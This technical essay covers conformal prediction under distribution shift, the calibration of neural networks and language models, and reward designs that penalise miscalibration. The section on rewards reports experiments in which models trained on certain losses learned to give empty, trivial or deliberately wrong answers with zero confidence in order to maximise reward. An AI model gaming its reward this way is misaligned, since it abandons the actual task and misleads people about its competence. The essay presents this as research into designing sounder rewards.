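The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all inputs, so coverage can differ between classes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows this with skin photographs from seven classes. Overall coverage met the target, but the prediction sets covered ordinary moles more often than the target and the other six classes, including melanoma, less often.

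The marginal guarantee also does not extend to sets of a particular size. Some medical studies act only on sets with a single diagnosis, as if 90% of those had to be right. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that in a two-class problem, 90% coverage could mean that 80% of sets contain only the correct class, 10% contain only the wrong class and 10% contain both. It could also mean that 90% of sets contain both classes and 10% contain only the wrong one, in which case all the single-class sets are wrong.

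Conditional coverage, which requires 90% coverage for each input, would solve these problems for patients grouped by their inputs, but no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, unless the distribution is discrete, any method with this guarantee produces intervals of infinite expected length for numerical outcomes.

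The reason is clearest for a patient whose measurements exactly match no earlier case. Another distribution could be almost identical to the true one but give patients in a tiny region around this one entirely different outcomes. A sample would probably contain nobody from that region, so the method could not tell the two distributions apart. For its guarantee to hold under both, the method has to allow for any outcome. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews similar difficulties for weaker targets, and for intervals meant to contain the conditional mean or median.

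Two weaker guarantees are attainable. An engineer can calibrate separately within a few groups chosen in advance, which guarantees 90% coverage in each group but requires enough labelled cases from each. The engineer can also calibrate separately for each true class, with one threshold per diagnosis. Alternatively, conditional coverage can hold in the limit of unlimited data. Azizi and colleagues prove this for their intervals, provided that enough of the underlying models converge to the true function and the noise estimates also converge. Extending the guarantee to individual inputs therefore requires an assumption about training.

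### How exchangeability fails

Mehrtens and colleagues tested the method on distinguishing tumour from normal tissue in microscope images, using the CAMELYON17 collection of 50 slides from five clinics. They trained five networks on images from three clinics, and the networks reached 97.56% accuracy on held-out images from those clinics. They then drew ten calibration sets of 1,000 images for each network.

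Coverage matched the target on test images from the same clinics but fell short on images from the other two clinics, although the networks and thresholds were unchanged. It failed again when the researchers resampled the test images from the original clinics to change the proportions of tumour and normal tissue. They plot these failures as curves over a range of targets. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the other two clinics restored coverage there.

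Coverage can fall when the class proportions change because the prediction sets may cover some classes better than others. Suppose the sets cover 98% of normal images and 82% of tumour images. Coverage is 90% on an equal mixture, but 85% at a clinic where 80% of the images show tumours. Setting a separate threshold for each true class would prevent this loss, because if coverage is at least 90% in every class, it is at least 90% in any mixture of them. This holds only if the distribution of images within each class stays the same.

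A similar problem arises when data drift over time or successive cases depend on each other. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) found that, in data on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals stayed far below the 90% target for a long stretch.

Engineers can also break exchangeability by using the calibration cases to choose the model. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good scores, whose errors on the calibration cases are unrelated, and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals. With 100 cases and a 90% target, average coverage falls to about 84%, because the score with the narrowest intervals tends to be one whose threshold came out too low by chance. Real candidates usually have related errors, which makes the drop smaller. Azizi and colleagues face a mild form of this problem when they choose the ratio of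 their two kinds of uncertainty. Their main experiments use the same 20% of the data for that choice and for calibration, and a second version splits that 20% in half to obtain a stronger guarantee.

### A bound on the lost coverage

Barber and colleagues bound the damage without assuming exchangeability. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the test case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after swapping the ith calibration case with the test case. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Each calibration case gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the engineer must fix before seeing the data. Then

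coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

The method divides each weight by 1 + Σ wᵢ and assigns the remaining weight, 1/(1 + Σ wᵢ), to an infinite score that stands for the test case. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative normalized weight reaches 1 − α. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that setting every weight to 1 recovers ordinary conformal prediction. The bound therefore also limits how badly the unweighted method can fail.

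If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage. If they are only independent, the distance for the ith swap is at most 2dᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the ith calibration case and the test case. A stronger version of the bound compares only the scores, so a change in inputs that do not affect the model's predictions does not lower the guaranteed coverage.

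Suppose that a distribution drifts steadily and that a case from k days ago is at distance 0.001k from today's. With one case a day for 1,000 days and equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by 67 points, so a 90% target guarantees only 23%. If each day's weight is instead 0.95 times the next day's, the possible loss drops to 3.8 points and the guarantee rises to 86.2%. But the weights then add up to only 19, so the threshold depends on a few recent weeks and is less stable. With a factor of 0.9 or less, the infinite score takes up too much of the total weight, and every interval becomes infinite.

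This example assumed a known drift rate. In practice nobody knows the distances, and Barber and colleagues say that users of the method implicitly assume that the weighted sum of the distances is small. They suggest that users can choose sensible weights from rough knowledge, such as knowing that recent cases resemble the next one more than old cases do. This seems like reasonable advice, but rough knowledge isn't enough to calculate the guaranteed coverage.

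### Repairs and the information they need

Likelihood-ratio weights need more precise knowledge and can handle larger shifts. Barber and colleagues describe this method, which Tibshirani and others published in 2019. It assumes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome for a given input does not. Each case's weight is how often its input occurs in deployment divided by how often that input occurs in the calibration data. If 80% of the calibration patients but only 20% of a new hospital's patients are under 60, and the inputs differ in no other way, patients under 60 get a weight of 0.25 and older ones a weight of 4.

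For images, the ratio is hard to estimate because it involves thousands of pixel values. Barber and colleagues note that with wrong ratios, this method has no guarantee even when the data were exchangeable all along, whereas their own fixed weights keep a guarantee in that case. A related version handles changes in how often each label occurs, provided that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

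Online adjustment needs no model of the shift, but it needs the true answer soon after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès proposed it in 2021. In its simplest form, the miss rate αₜ used to set the next threshold changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target miss rate α of 10% and a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which enlarges the next set, and a success raises it by 0.001. The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Once αₜ falls below 0 the set contains every answer and cannot miss, and once αₜ exceeds 1 the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. If it starts at 10%, the average miss rate over T cases differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). This is 9.1 points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000.

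The result holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary, but it guarantees only average coverage over time. A method that listed every possible answer on nine days out of every ten and none on the tenth would also have 90% coverage.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) assumes access to unlabelled inputs from deployment instead of true labels that arrive promptly. A classifier's score for every possible label can be computed without knowing the true label. For example, if the score is one minus the label's probability and the model gives three labels 60%, 30% and 10%, the true label's score must be 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9. The lowest scores across all deployment inputs form one distribution and the highest scores form another, and the unknown distribution of true-label scores lies between them.

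This leads to a bound on the total coverage gap, which is the difference between coverage in calibration and in deployment, averaged over all targets from 0% to 100%. One form of the bound uses the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport theory, which for scores is the area between two cumulative distribution curves. The method chooses weights for the calibration cases that make the bound as small as possible. Because the lowest and highest scores can be far apart, the researchers also tried a narrower pair, made by drawing a label for each input either from the model's probabilities or at random. The true scores usually lay between these two distributions, but this is not guaranteed.

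They tested both versions on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs from 1,000 classes, corrupted by effects such as fog and noise at five levels of severity. The target coverage was 90%. The table gives the actual coverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

| Calibration | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.7% (3) | 58.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) |
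| Estimated likelihood ratios | 84.0% (5) | 71.7% (13) | 48.2% (29) |
| Transport, lowest and highest scores | 92.7% (18) | 89.4% (72) | 74.7% (151) |
| Transport, model's and random labels | 94.8% (29) | 93.5% (123) | 84.0% (266) |
| Ideal correction | 89.8% (11) | 89.9% (80) | 89.7% (339) |

Transport recovers most of the lost coverage, and it did about equally well when the researchers also shifted the labels. A competing method scales the threshold by the entropy of the model's outputs. Its coverage at severity 3 fell from 93.7% to 59.7% once the labels shifted too, which is hardly better than no correction. The two transport versions still miss the target by 15 and 6 points at severity 5, where even the ideal sets contain a third of all classes. Correia and Louizos also warn that when there is little or no shift, their weights can give worse coverage than leaving the calibration unchanged.

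Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use unlabelled inputs differently. They calibrate on deployment inputs and treat the classifier's own predictions as the true labels. Their theorem assumes that each class is as common as before and that the inputs within each class have moved only a limited distance. It guarantees a coverage of at least

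1 − α − L − M · ρ,

where L is a loss on the original data that counts every wrong answer as 1 and narrowly correct ones in part. M limits how fast the classifier's margin between labels can change as the input moves, and ρ is the average distance that the inputs have moved within their classes. If L is 0.15 and M · ρ is 0.10, a target of 80% guarantees only 55%.

These pseudo-labels make the classifier look more accurate than it is, so the threshold is too low. With the researchers' score, and barring ties, every set with a finite threshold contains one label or none, and coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with the smallest shift reported, coverage was 42% against a target of 80%. Calibrating on the original data and ignoring the shift gave 75% coverage.

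An improved version replaces the pseudo-label with a random label where the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold. In the same test, it covered 93% with sets of 15 labels on average. Calibration on true labels from the shifted data reached the target with sets of about six. But on MNIST under the strongest shift, the improved version covered only 53%. Siahkali and colleagues prove that it never covers less than plain pseudo-labels, but this doesn't guarantee that it reaches the target.

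Generalised predictive systems output a band of cumulative probability distributions instead of a single forecast, and guarantee that at least one distribution in the band is calibrated. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) extends them to data that are not exchangeable. It weights each of the n + 1 cases by the probability that it is the test case, given the values of all the cases but not their order. These probabilities all equal 1/(n + 1) under exchangeability but differ under a shift.

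Since these weights are usually estimates, the method allows each true weight to lie within a stated range around its estimate. If the ranges contain all the true weights with 95% probability, the widened band contains a calibrated distribution with at least 95% probability. The band can become much wider. Suppose 70 of 100 similar past cases, all with equal estimated weights, had outcomes below some limit. If the weights are exact, the band for the probability of staying below the limit runs from 69.3% to 70.3%. If each true weight could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, the band runs from 36% to 90%. The wider band reflects the uncertainty about the shift, but a user still does not learn which distribution in it is the calibrated one. The formulas for these bands assume covariate shift, although the general theorem with known weights does not.

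### Whether the repaired guarantees can be checked

Statistical tests can detect violations of exchangeability, but passing one does not establish that exchangeability holds now, let alone that it will hold next month. The repairs differ mainly in whether their conditions can be checked with unlabelled deployment inputs or only with true answers.

| Repair | What unlabelled inputs can show | What only true answers can show |
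|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Whether the inputs have drifted | How far the distribution of scores has drifted |
| Likelihood ratios | Roughly, the ratio itself | Whether outcomes still depend on inputs in the same way |
| Online adjustment | Nothing about coverage | Past coverage, directly |
| Optimal transport | A bound on the average gap over all targets | Coverage at the chosen target |
| Pseudo-labels | Whether the inputs have moved overall | The share of each class and the movement within it |
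| Generalised predictive systems | Whether the estimated weights fit the new inputs | Whether outcomes still depend on inputs in the same way |

The conditions in the right-hand column matter most. If a disease starts to look different under the microscope, or a new treatment changes who recovers, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, possibly with no visible change in the inputs. Coverage could then fail even with correct likelihood ratios. The transport bound that uses the lowest and highest scores still holds, up to sampling error, but it is often too loose to be informative about a 90% target.

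An engineer who has true answers from deployment can check coverage without any of these theorems. If true coverage is 90%, the coverage observed on 1,000 independent cases has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Another 1,000 cases are enough to set a new threshold, as Mehrtens and colleagues did for the new clinics, and the ordinary guarantee then applies as long as later cases resemble those. Recalibrating this way is simpler than any of the repairs and usually safer, but it has to be done at each site and needs monitoring after release to show when to repeat it. Except for online adjustment, the repairs are mainly useful when true answers are expensive or arrive late, which is also when the conditions for their guarantees are hardest to check.

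## Experiments on models trained by minimising a prediction loss

Conformal prediction guarantees the coverage of its prediction sets however the model was trained, but a user who reads the model's stated probabilities also needs to know whether they are calibrated. Researchers have measured the calibration of many networks trained on cross-entropy and related losses, and found that some were badly overconfident while others were close to calibrated.

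Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image classifiers of the time were often overconfident, and that cross-entropy on new images tended to get worse during training while accuracy was still improving. Temperature scaling became the usual fix. It multiplies the logits by a factor β, though engineers mostly quote the temperature T = 1/β, so a temperature above 1 lowers confidence. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, write that the best temperature for networks trained on cross-entropy is between 1.5 and 3 in most reports. With two classes, a temperature of 2 reduces a forecast of 95% to 81%.

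Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that later image classifiers were much better calibrated than earlier ones in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) measured how calibration deteriorates under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. Shift is a separate problem, and the other experiments in this section mostly avoid it by testing on data much like the training data.

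Błasiok and colleagues attribute the difference between the early and late results to the gap between training loss and test loss. The gap is large when a network is trained many times on a small dataset, and close to zero when most examples appear only once. Komisarenko and Kull still reuse data heavily, training each network for 350 passes over 45,000 images.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also notes that developers of language models watch the test loss and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the test loss has started to rise.

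### Calibration and refinement are best at different times

If habit alone explained miscalibration, an image classifier stopped at its lowest held-out loss should be calibrated. Berta and colleagues trained two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained each network ten times on each dataset, for 300 passes through the data, and kept 10% of the training images for validation. After every pass, they fitted a temperature to the validation images. They estimated the refinement error as the loss that remained after scaling, and the calibration error as the amount by which scaling reduced the loss.

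The calibration error and the refinement error reached their minima at different times. In one run with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the calibration error reached its minimum first, then rose while the refinement error was still falling. The total loss was lowest between these two minima. The researchers trained this network without weight decay to exaggerate the effect, so the run doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

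Their explanation is that once a network separates the classes in its training sample, it becomes overconfident on new images, though it may still be getting better at classifying them.

The same thing happens in logistic regression with many inputs, where Berta and colleagues can calculate both errors. The refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The calibration error is zero when the vector's length matches how well that direction separates the classes, but nothing in training ensures that the best direction and the right length occur together. As the penalty on the weights decreases, the calibration error usually reaches its minimum first if most inputs are about equally informative, while the refinement error does so first if a few good inputs are hidden among many poor ones.

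Berta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the pass with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and recalibrating the network from that pass. The table gives the test cross-entropy for this rule and for the usual one. Both results are measured after a final temperature scaling, and each number is an average over ten runs.

| Dataset and network | Pass with the lowest loss | Pass with the lowest loss after scaling |
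|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-100 the improvement is about 3% and well outside the uncertainty between runs. On the other two datasets it is close to that uncertainty or within it. The usual rule also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by half a percentage point (94.6% instead of 95.1%), which may be one reason developers who care about accuracy train past the lowest loss.

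The researchers repeated the comparison on 196 tables of numerical and categorical data, using boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. The advantage became clear only for tables with about 10,000 cases or more. With fewer cases, the validation set was small and the results were too noisy to show which rule was better.

The most telling result for the local optimality account is that a post-processing gap remained after early stopping. When Berta and colleagues followed the usual rule and stopped training the image networks at the lowest validation loss, temperature scaling still reduced the test loss significantly.

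This makes sense because early stopping only compares the few hundred networks that one training run passes through. A less confident version of one of them may have a lower test loss, but training does not push toward it, since lower confidence would raise the training loss. When every example is new, each training step instead follows an estimate of the population loss, and excess confidence raises that estimate on average. The amount of fresh data therefore seems a better explanation than early stopping, although both probably contribute.

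### How an improper loss can improve calibration

Focal loss is not proper, but it often produces better calibrated image classifiers than cross-entropy does. If the model gives the true answer probability p, the focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · ln p.

When γ = 0, this is cross-entropy. A larger γ reduces the loss on cases the model already gets right with high confidence, so training concentrates on the harder ones.

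Komisarenko and Kull give an example in which the same input occurs 100 times in the training sample, 80 times with a positive label and 20 with a negative one. Cross-entropy is lowest at a forecast of 80%, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest between 62% and 63%. A model that minimised focal loss perfectly would therefore be underconfident on its own training data.

Focal loss is provably equivalent to a proper loss applied after a fixed function that raises confidence. For two classes and γ = 2, the function turns 63% into 80% and 75% into 95%. Training on focal loss therefore amounts to adding this function as a last layer, training the extended network on a proper loss, and removing the layer before use.

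Suppose the extended network is overconfident on new images, as usual, and assigns 95% probability to answers that are right 80% of the time. Without the last layer, its forecast is 75%, which is slightly too low. With γ = 1, the forecast would be 84%, which is slightly too high. The two errors cancel only if γ happens to match the amount of overfitting.

Komisarenko and Kull tested this with ResNet-50, another standard image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They trained it five times for each loss and dataset, then chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on validation images. The table shows that temperature, followed in brackets by the ECE on test images after scaling, in percentage points.

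| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.72 (1.03) | 1.45 (3.01) | 1.40 (5.57) |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 1.13 (1.05) | 1.15 (1.66) | 1.20 (3.27) |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 0.77 (1.48) | 0.91 (1.28) | 0.98 (2.21) |
| Focal, γ = 7 | 0.44 (0.66) | 0.65 (1.83) | 0.85 (1.01) |

The temperatures show that, before recalibration, all three networks trained on cross-entropy were overconfident and those trained with γ = 7 were underconfident. The network trained with γ = 3 needed almost no correction on TinyImageNet but a substantial one on CIFAR-10.

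Focal loss also left a lower ECE after temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Berta and colleagues cite a contrary 2021 result, that changing the loss improves calibration before recalibration but not after it. Accuracy fell from 95.0% with cross-entropy to 93.1% with focal loss at γ = 7 on CIFAR-10, but rose from 49.9% to 50.9% on TinyImageNet.

Focal loss therefore works by using underconfidence to offset the overconfidence caused by overfitting. With unlimited data the overfitting would disappear and the underconfidence would remain, so events with a true probability of 80% would get forecasts of 63%. An engineer has to choose γ on held-out data for each dataset, and the evidence that the model is calibrated then comes from those data.

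### Grouping a language model's answers by meaning

A base language model is trained with a cross-entropy loss only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Earlier experiments had found that the token probabilities of base models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. This doesn't settle whether the models are calibrated when they answer freely. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning, so the probability of any one of them isn't the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

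In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple measure that confidence by asking a model the same question 50 times, at its normal level of randomness, and grouping the responses by meaning. The semantic confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if the largest group is right on 70% of questions with that confidence.

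They used four datasets: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder, mostly competition-level mathematics problems (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen for their difficulty (SimpleQA). A simple program could extract and compare most of the mathematical answers. For the trivia and factual questions, a second language model extracted short answers from full sentences and judged which ones meant the same thing.

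The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Some were base models and others were "instruct" models, which developers train further to follow instructions. Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning. These combinations gave more than 650 evaluations, each on up to 10,000 questions.

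A confidence of 70% measured from 50 samples has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The most common answer's share of the samples also tends to exceed its true probability. If a model chose at random among 100 equally likely answers, the most common answer in 50 samples would have a share of about 6%, although its true probability is 1%.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of the ECE that averages over nearby confidence levels, in this case those within roughly five points. Averaging reduces the noise, but errors in opposite directions at nearly equal confidence can cancel, as in the umbrella example. The evaluations can therefore show whether a model is well calibrated or badly overconfident, but not whether its error is one point or two.

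### Why predicting tokens might calibrate whole answers

Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism with three links, and they prove only one of them in full.

The proved link extends the local optimality theorem to grouped answers. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no reweighting of its largest group lowers the cross-entropy. The reweighting must apply the same rule to every question with the same confidence. For example, it could lower the probability of all responses in the largest group whenever that group has 70% of the probability. The theorem also has a version for approximate calibration.

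Another link concerns whether a language model can carry out such a reweighting. It produces one token at a time, so it has to begin adjusting before the answer is complete. Let g be the chance that the finished response will belong to the largest group if a particular token comes next. The reweighting then multiplies the probability of that token by

1 + (r − 1) · g,

where r is the factor by which the odds of the largest group should change, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

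Suppose a model gives 70% to Paris but is right on only 60% of the questions where it gives its answer 70%. The odds should fall from 7 : 3 to 6 : 4, so r is about 0.64. The first word of the response then changes as follows.

| First word | Old probability | g | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 35% | 100% | 0.64 | 30% |
| The | 50% | 70% | 0.75 | 50% |
| Rome | 15% | 0% | 1 | 20% |

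After "The", similar adjustments reduce the chance of Paris from 70% to 60%, so the total probability of Paris falls to 30% + 50% × 60% = 60%. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires the value of g for every possible next word, including "The", which does not reveal the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small, shallow circuit can compute the new probabilities from these values, but they do not prove that gradient descent would learn to do so.

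The remaining assumption is that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. A theorem supports this in a simpler case, where minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves no improvement that small networks can represent.

The mechanism predicts calibration where a base model could estimate from the question alone how likely it is to end up with each answer. This requires the model to predict only its own responses, not which answer is correct, so the ability can be tested without an answer key.

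### Three predictions

The first prediction is that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. Nearly all were, on all four datasets and with both short answers and full sentences. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be calibrated if it spreads its responses over many answers when it doesn't know the right one.

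The mechanism gives no reason to expect calibration after training on something other than a proper loss, such as human preferences or rewards. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. To isolate the cause, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it. The first was trained further to imitate example responses, which again minimises cross-entropy. The second was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

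This comparison supports the idea that the loss matters more than additional training as such. However, it covers only one family of models, and it can't fully separate the effect of the loss from that of the training data, because DPO changes both.

The last prediction is that reasoning before answering worsens calibration. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually can't predict its answer until it has worked through the steps, so it lacks the values of g that the correction needs. Base models that were calibrated when they answered mathematics problems immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. Instruct models that reasoned first were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

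Underconfidence here means that the semantic confidence is lower than the accuracy of the most common answer. Suppose that on nearly every problem, 30 of the 50 attempts give the correct answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones. The semantic confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is almost always right. The 60% figure is far too low for a vote over all 50 attempts, but about right for a single attempt, which is correct 60% of the time.

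Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had suggested versions of all three predictions before they made them, including the damage to calibration from preference training. They contribute a single explanation and a much larger set of measurements.

### Testing the mechanism with an adapter

The researchers also tested the mechanism more directly by measuring whether a base model can predict its own answers. They added a small set of extra trainable weights, called an adapter, to a Qwen2.5 model. They trained the adapter to give the final answer immediately, with the same probabilities as in the original model's 50 grouped responses. If the model normally reasons first, the adapter had to match the distribution of its final answers without the reasoning.

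They did this on GSM8K for five model sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the three response styles. On 2,000 held-out problems, they measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the distribution of the original model's answers. The original model was well calibrated where this distance was small, but not where it was large.

This result agrees with the mechanism, but it rests on 15 points from one family of models and one dataset. Most of the points with a large distance come from models that reasoned first, so the correlation partly repeats the contrast between reasoning and direct answers. A more informative point comes from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. It was a base model that did not reason first, so it should have been well calibrated under the rule that base models are calibrated unless they reason, but it was poorly calibrated and also hard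 for the adapter to predict.

Because calibration and local optimality are equivalent here, the evaluations do not show how a calibrated base model became locally optimal. Nakkiran and colleagues did not measure the post-processing gap during pretraining, so they could not see whether training closed it, or closed it sooner where the correction was easier to learn.

The possible improvement in loss is also small. Correcting a confidence of 70% to 60% lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.023 per answer, and such questions make up a small part of the training text. The general quality of a model's predictions might therefore produce calibration in some other way. A stronger test would deliberately make a base model overconfident, continue its pretraining on fresh text, and record whether the gap closes first where an adapter can easily predict the answers.

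The theory also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a different result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it does not meet this condition. Good calibration on trivia and school mathematics is therefore little evidence of good calibration on questions about a company's internal documents or an unusual medical case. A user would also have to sample many responses per question to obtain the model's confidence.

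### Results from 2026

The chat template, the fixed format that normally marks who is speaking in an instruct model's input, is unlikely to have caused the miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways and found that instruct models were significantly worse calibrated than base models whichever template they received. This measure differs from agreement between samples, so the result supports the finding about post-training but does not replicate it exactly.

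In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report a result that is harder to reconcile with the second and third predictions. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 language models on seven datasets of scientific and mathematical questions. When a model had to answer with a single letter, instruction training made the token probabilities less calibrated in most model families. Many instruct models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whatever the question. These single-letter results agree with Nakkiran and colleagues.

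The researchers then had instruct and reasoning models write ten long answers to each prompt, and measured confidence as the share of those answers that reached the same conclusion. The average length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest dataset to 2,403 on the hardest. By this measure the models were well calibrated, even though they had been post-trained and reasoned before answering.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the models to judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, and the distribution of these judgements is easier to predict than that of open-ended answers. They used 250 questions per dataset and ten samples per prompt, so their estimates are coarser. They also left base models out of this part because those models did not handle the long tasks well enough, so the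 results can't show whether post-training made calibration worse.

Müller and colleagues also use a lenient summary measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A model that is right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time at confidences of 50%, 70% and 90% would have a perfect correlation, even though it is overconfident by 20 points when its confidence is 90%. They publish reliability diagrams and ECE values as well, so their conclusion does not depend on the correlation alone.

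This result does not contradict the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training or reasoning but does not rule it out. The miscalibrated instruct models in their own evaluations are weak support for the theory, because calibrated ones would not have counted against it. The base models that answered directly are stronger support, since widespread miscalibration among them would have contradicted the theory.

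## Experiments on language models trained on rewards

After learning to predict text, most language models go through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. For mathematics and programming, the usual reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward improves accuracy but does not reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Several groups have therefore added a penalty for miscalibration, and they disagree about whether the penalty reduces accuracy.

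### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

If an answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p.

This does not depend on q.

A reward for correct answers favours overconfidence when confidence is measured by agreement between samples, as Nakkiran and colleagues measured it for base models. Suppose one answer to a certain kind of question is right 60% of the time and another is right 40% of the time, and the model cannot tell which case it faces. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. It is then right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, but it would be right with probability 0.6 if it always gave the more common answer. The reward therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer in every sample, which amounts to 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60%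 of the time.

### Subtracting the squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence after its answer and use the reward

R − (q − R)²,

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 70% confidence, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49. The expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the first section, so the expected reward is

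p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model's confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right, and that maximum is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Without the R term, an honest model's expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. Damani and colleagues tested this by training a model further on the squared error alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

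The logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, is also proper, but it does not combine with R so safely. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.3 this is about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever p is below about 0.65. A larger reward for correct answers would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

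The prediction held in an artificial task where the model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible outcomes. It could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. When trained with the squared error, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.02. It gave the invalid answer almost every time when trained with the logarithmic score.

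### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers left out one or both of the relevant ones so that some uncertainty was unavoidable. They tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

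| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

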